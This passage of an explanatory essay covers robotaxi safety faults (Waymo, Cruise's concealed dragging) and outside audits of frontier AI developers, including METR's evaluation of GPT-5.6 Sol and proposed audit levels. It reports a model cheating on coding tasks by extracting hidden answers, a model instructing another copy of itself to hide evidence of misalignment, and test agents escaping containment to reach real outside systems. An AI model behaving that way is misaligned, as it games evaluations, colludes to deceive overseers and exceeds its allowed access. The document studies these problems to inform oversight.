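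The fix didn't stop every illegal pass, but it may still have made them less frequent. The August software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA was reviewing almost a year after it. Waymo was also driving more, covering about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone. The rate of illegal passes could therefore have fallen sharply even if most of the incidents came after the fix. To tell whether it did, NHTSA needs to know how many school buses the cars met in each period.

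The remaining incidents may also have other causes. The recall addressed cars that moved because their software determined they were in the way. It didn't address mistakes by remote assistants, even though someone on the bus would see the same result. NHTSA says it wants to identify the causes of the later incidents, and until it does, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the original fault remains.

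### Construction zones and flooded roads

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

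Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had failed to recognise construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. This partly resembles the school bus fault, in which one sensible rule overrode another. Waymo updated the software, made it easier for remote assistants to help, and began to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

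On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, despite the measures Waymo took after the incidents in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

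Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company also suspended freeway rides in every other market and gave no date for resuming them, though it kept testing there with people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Koopman welcomed the ban as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" (WFTV, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*).

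Waymo acted faster on another fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected deep floodwater and slowed but didn't stop. The same day, the company barred its cars from faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes this restriction as a temporary remedy while Waymo worked on a permanent one. The restriction is sensible because a company can keep cars away from a danger long before it can show that new software handles it. But it depends on predicting where the danger will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

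The public record shows how most of these faults came to light:

| Fault | How people found it |
|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Waymo's monitoring, a media report from Atlanta and the Austin school district |
| School buses, after the fix | The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Waymo, after an empty car drove on into the water |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Waymo's review of incidents, one of which alarmed a passenger and led to a police chase |
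| Freeway police vehicles, November 2026 | Highway patrol officers at the scene, and a video that spread online |

None of these sources reports that an outside auditor found a fault. Like accident reports, the table leaves out faults that people caught before release. But it shows that serious faults got past all of Waymo's checks, and that several of the company's fixes were incomplete.

### How a low crash rate and a repeated fault can both be true

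Crash rates can't reveal a fault that hasn't yet caused a crash. Waymo's illegal passes of school buses injured nobody, so they don't appear in its injury figures. Even if one had injured a child, Waymo's rate over the whole period would have risen only from about 0.675 to 0.678 injury crashes per million miles.

An average can also hide poor performance in an unusual situation. Suppose human drivers have 99 injury crashes in ordinary traffic and one in a construction zone, while a driverless fleet covering the same distance has 17 and three. The fleet has 80% fewer crashes overall but is three times as dangerous to road workers. Waymo's published comparison doesn't show how dangerous its cars are on freeways, because the human baseline excludes freeways.

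Driverless cars also make the same mistakes as one another. If a human driver misreads a set of cones, the next driver will often read them correctly. All of Waymo's cars run much the same software, and seven of them entered closed lanes on a single day. Knight and Leveson found a weaker form of this dependence between separately written programs. As with the Airbus update, both faults and good fixes can spread quickly through a whole fleet.

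Koopman argues that safety dashboards based on totals can serve as public relations that play down such cases, according to Infobae. That seems too dismissive of Waymo's injury data, which the insurance institute's study broadly supports. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver on city streets has good reason to prefer the Waymo. But a regulator also has to decide whether a known danger is acceptable, and a good average isn't enough to decide that. California's ban reflects this distinction by keeping Waymo off freeways while letting it continue to carry passengers on other streets.

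Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, and five human drivers passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo may therefore be right that its cars do better than human drivers, but outsiders would need the number of illegal passes per encounter for both groups to check. A careful and competent driver, the standard in the British Act, would still be expected to stop every time.

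### When the company controls the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence passes through the company. Waymo reports its own crashes and mileage, and supplied the documents that TÜV SÜD read. In December 2025, NHTSA also had to ask Waymo for information about its school bus incidents (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). This evidence is reliable only if the company gives a full and honest account, which Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, failed to do in 2023.

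On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met California's DMV the next day to show it a video of the crash. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. None of the staff at the meeting mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The firm didn't find that Cruise's leaders had set out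 to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA, and later agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

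An auditor of Cruise's safety case could have been misled in the same way. If the file had described a crash in which the car braked and stopped, the auditor might have accepted it as evidence that the emergency response worked. The data recorders in the new UN rules should make it harder to mislead auditors like this, if investigators can read the data without the company choosing the extract. Britain's criminal penalties for withholding safety information give companies another reason to be open.

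Evidence from outside the company also helps. Austin's school district had its own recordings of Waymo's cars, so it could challenge Waymo's claim that it had fixed them. California's DMV didn't have its own recording of the Cruise crash, and received the full video ten days after meeting with Cruise, only after asking for it.

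## Outside audits of AI developers

An outside auditor of an AI developer has much the same problem as the officials who dealt with Cruise, because the company holds most of the evidence. The company usually decides which versions of a model the auditor can test and which documents they can read, and it often has a say in what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more demanding audits for frontier developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. They also acknowledge how little today's assessments can establish.

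### What an auditor would examine

A model that refuses dangerous requests in a test can still be part of an unsafe system. The company might connect it to a new tool the week after the audit, or give one large customer a version with fewer safeguards. Attackers might split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts, or steal the model's weights and run it without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole.

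They therefore want auditors to examine the company as well as its models. Auditors would test what the important models can do, with safeguards on and off, and try to get around the safeguards. They would find out how staff use AI inside the company, since internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product and may run on unreleased models. They would also read records of decisions and interview staff to learn whether the company followed its own rules before a release. The company's computing records could reveal a large training run that it had not disclosed.

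Published assessments cover much less than this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators mostly tested the models that customers use, for a few dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks, sometimes only days, and almost never saw training data or a model's internals. Some companies updated a model partway through a test, or switched to a weaker one at busy times without saying so. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Some tests in 2026, including OpenAI's cybersecurity testing (MLex, 2026), also failed to contain the AI agents, which reached real outside computer systems.

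### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state one of four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much the auditor saw and how much they took on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
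|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries several versions of one system and reads a few internal documents | The system showed no glaring problems in these tests | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
| 2, moderate | Months. Sees some of the model's internals, logs and past incidents, and interviews staff in several departments | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its rules for this release | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
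| 3, high | Several years. Sees all models, and can examine any record or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous. Several teams use tamper-evident records and make short-notice inspections | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

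An auditor at level 1 mostly accepts what the company tells them. An auditor at level 2 relies mainly on evidence they have checked, but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An auditor would need level 4 for something like an arms-control treaty, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. When they wrote, no one had achieved more than level 1. They thought level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

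The levels are a useful guide to what an auditor saw, but nobody has measured detection rates at each level by planting faults in AI companies and counting how many an auditor finds. More access makes it possible to find more, but auditors also need methods that work. In the sandbagging game, auditors did poorly even when they could retrain the models, which is more access than evaluators normally get.

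An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers change their systems so often. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's approval should lapse automatically when the company makes a significant change. That rule would have made sense for Waymo, whose August 2025 software release introduced the school bus fault. But there is no agreement on how large a change to an AI model should require a new audit.

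### What METR could not measure

One of the most informative published assessments is a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's unedited written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk. This level of access makes the assessment roughly a level 1 audit.

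METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success.

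Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that steals the answer might also have been able to work it out. Counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as the same skill as writing the program. METR also tried leaving these attempts out, but that removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. All three estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating.

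METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement. It had a more precise estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon it put at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

The outside evaluator's own test failed to give a usable answer, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the company's own results.

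METR focused more on what the model could do than on whether it would misbehave. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

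That is some evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works, but the incidents it caught were fairly overt, so they don't show what share of better-hidden misbehaviour it would catch. METR says it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether they had would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release.

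OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says they were checking for confidential information and that their review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Outside evaluators have also begun to check companies' reasoning. Brundage and colleagues describe how METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that two of its models would sabotage people's work, including the report's methods and evidence. In another case, METR read an unredacted safety document so it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Such reviews are possible even when tests of the model itself are inconclusive.

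### Who chooses and pays the auditor

More access won't help if auditors have a reason to keep quiet about what they find. AI developers usually choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who wants to test the next model has to stay on good terms with the company. The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in India.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial run with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Factories that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and sent the regulator a report. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

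Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the results.

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not look for a lenient one.
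2. They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

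The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories that had kept the old system, to measure how honest its audits were. There, 29% of the auditors' reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

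About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

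The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI to some extent. It shows that certification, rotation and the threat of a ban can all fail while the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. However, the auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure smoke and waste water, and needed a reason to do it honestly. Better incentives would make AI auditors report more of what they find, but an honest auditor may still be unable to tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

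Random re-checks are also harder with AI. An engineer can check a reading by returning to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but if a second team looks for a hidden ability in a model and finds nothing, both teams may have missed it. Re-checks would work better for the parts of an audit with repeatable answers. For example, a second team could rerun a sample of the tests or confirm that customers use the model that the auditor tested.

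Assigning auditors at random also requires having several to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time in specialised frontier AI evaluation. They want the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying on money from the companies being audited, and at level 3 they would require such independent funding.

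### New laws

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that makes Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

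The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must register with the state from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028 they must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, and hire an auditor every year to check that they comply.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The company can require them to read it on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must report any material failures to comply, assess the company's internal controls and sign the results. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

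The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The act bars the company from tying payment to the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These protections are worthwhile, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The audit provisions also don't include random re-checks.

In 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the SB 813 system as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. MLex sees the two laws as groundwork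 for compulsory audits.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code is presumed to comply with the AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

### Whether audits ask the right questions

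An auditor can confirm that a company follows its framework without asking whether the framework would prevent a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby raised a version of this problem in 2024, after examining the safety frameworks published by companies and governments. None of the frameworks mentioned backing up the AI with a separate safeguard that engineers can check more thoroughly, like the backup at Sizewell B. Bloomfield and Rushby used the phrase "the fox guarding the henhouse" to describe the frameworks' reliance on weak tests and further adjustments to the model.

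Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that a developer can do a proper hazard analysis of a general-purpose model, because it doesn't know how the model will be used. The same model might summarise medical records in one product and write software for a power company in another. The people who build each product have to work out what could go wrong with it, so an audit of the developer can't establish that any particular use is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to those people. They accept that applying traditional safety engineering to such models is difficult.

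Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that developers assess too narrow a set of risks. The commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul concentrated on malicious people using very powerful future systems. They were worried about harm from mediocre AI too, such as badly done work and a flood of unreliable information.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues addresses some of these objections. Under it, auditors would consider ordinary errors and social harms such as addiction to AI, and would examine how a model works with its safeguards. The Illinois law is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed by AI, or loss of control. Bad medical advice that a model gave to thousands of people one at a time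 would fall outside the definition.

An audit might also make a company look safe without changing what it does. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a strict one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many companies make vague claims about their safeguards and set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk, and they warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise".

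One reply is that holding companies to their own promises is still worthwhile. An Illinois auditor could expose a developer that publishes one policy and follows another, and a developer that weakens its framework has to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines are small, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter companies more.

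Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards against weak audits. Reports would list what the auditor did not examine and why, including anything the company refused to show. Auditors would treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation, like the system the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Illinois has so far adopted none of this inspection system. Its law lets the developer decide what to redact from the published report, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. The auditor will have seen the full text and could at least say whether the redactions are reasonable.
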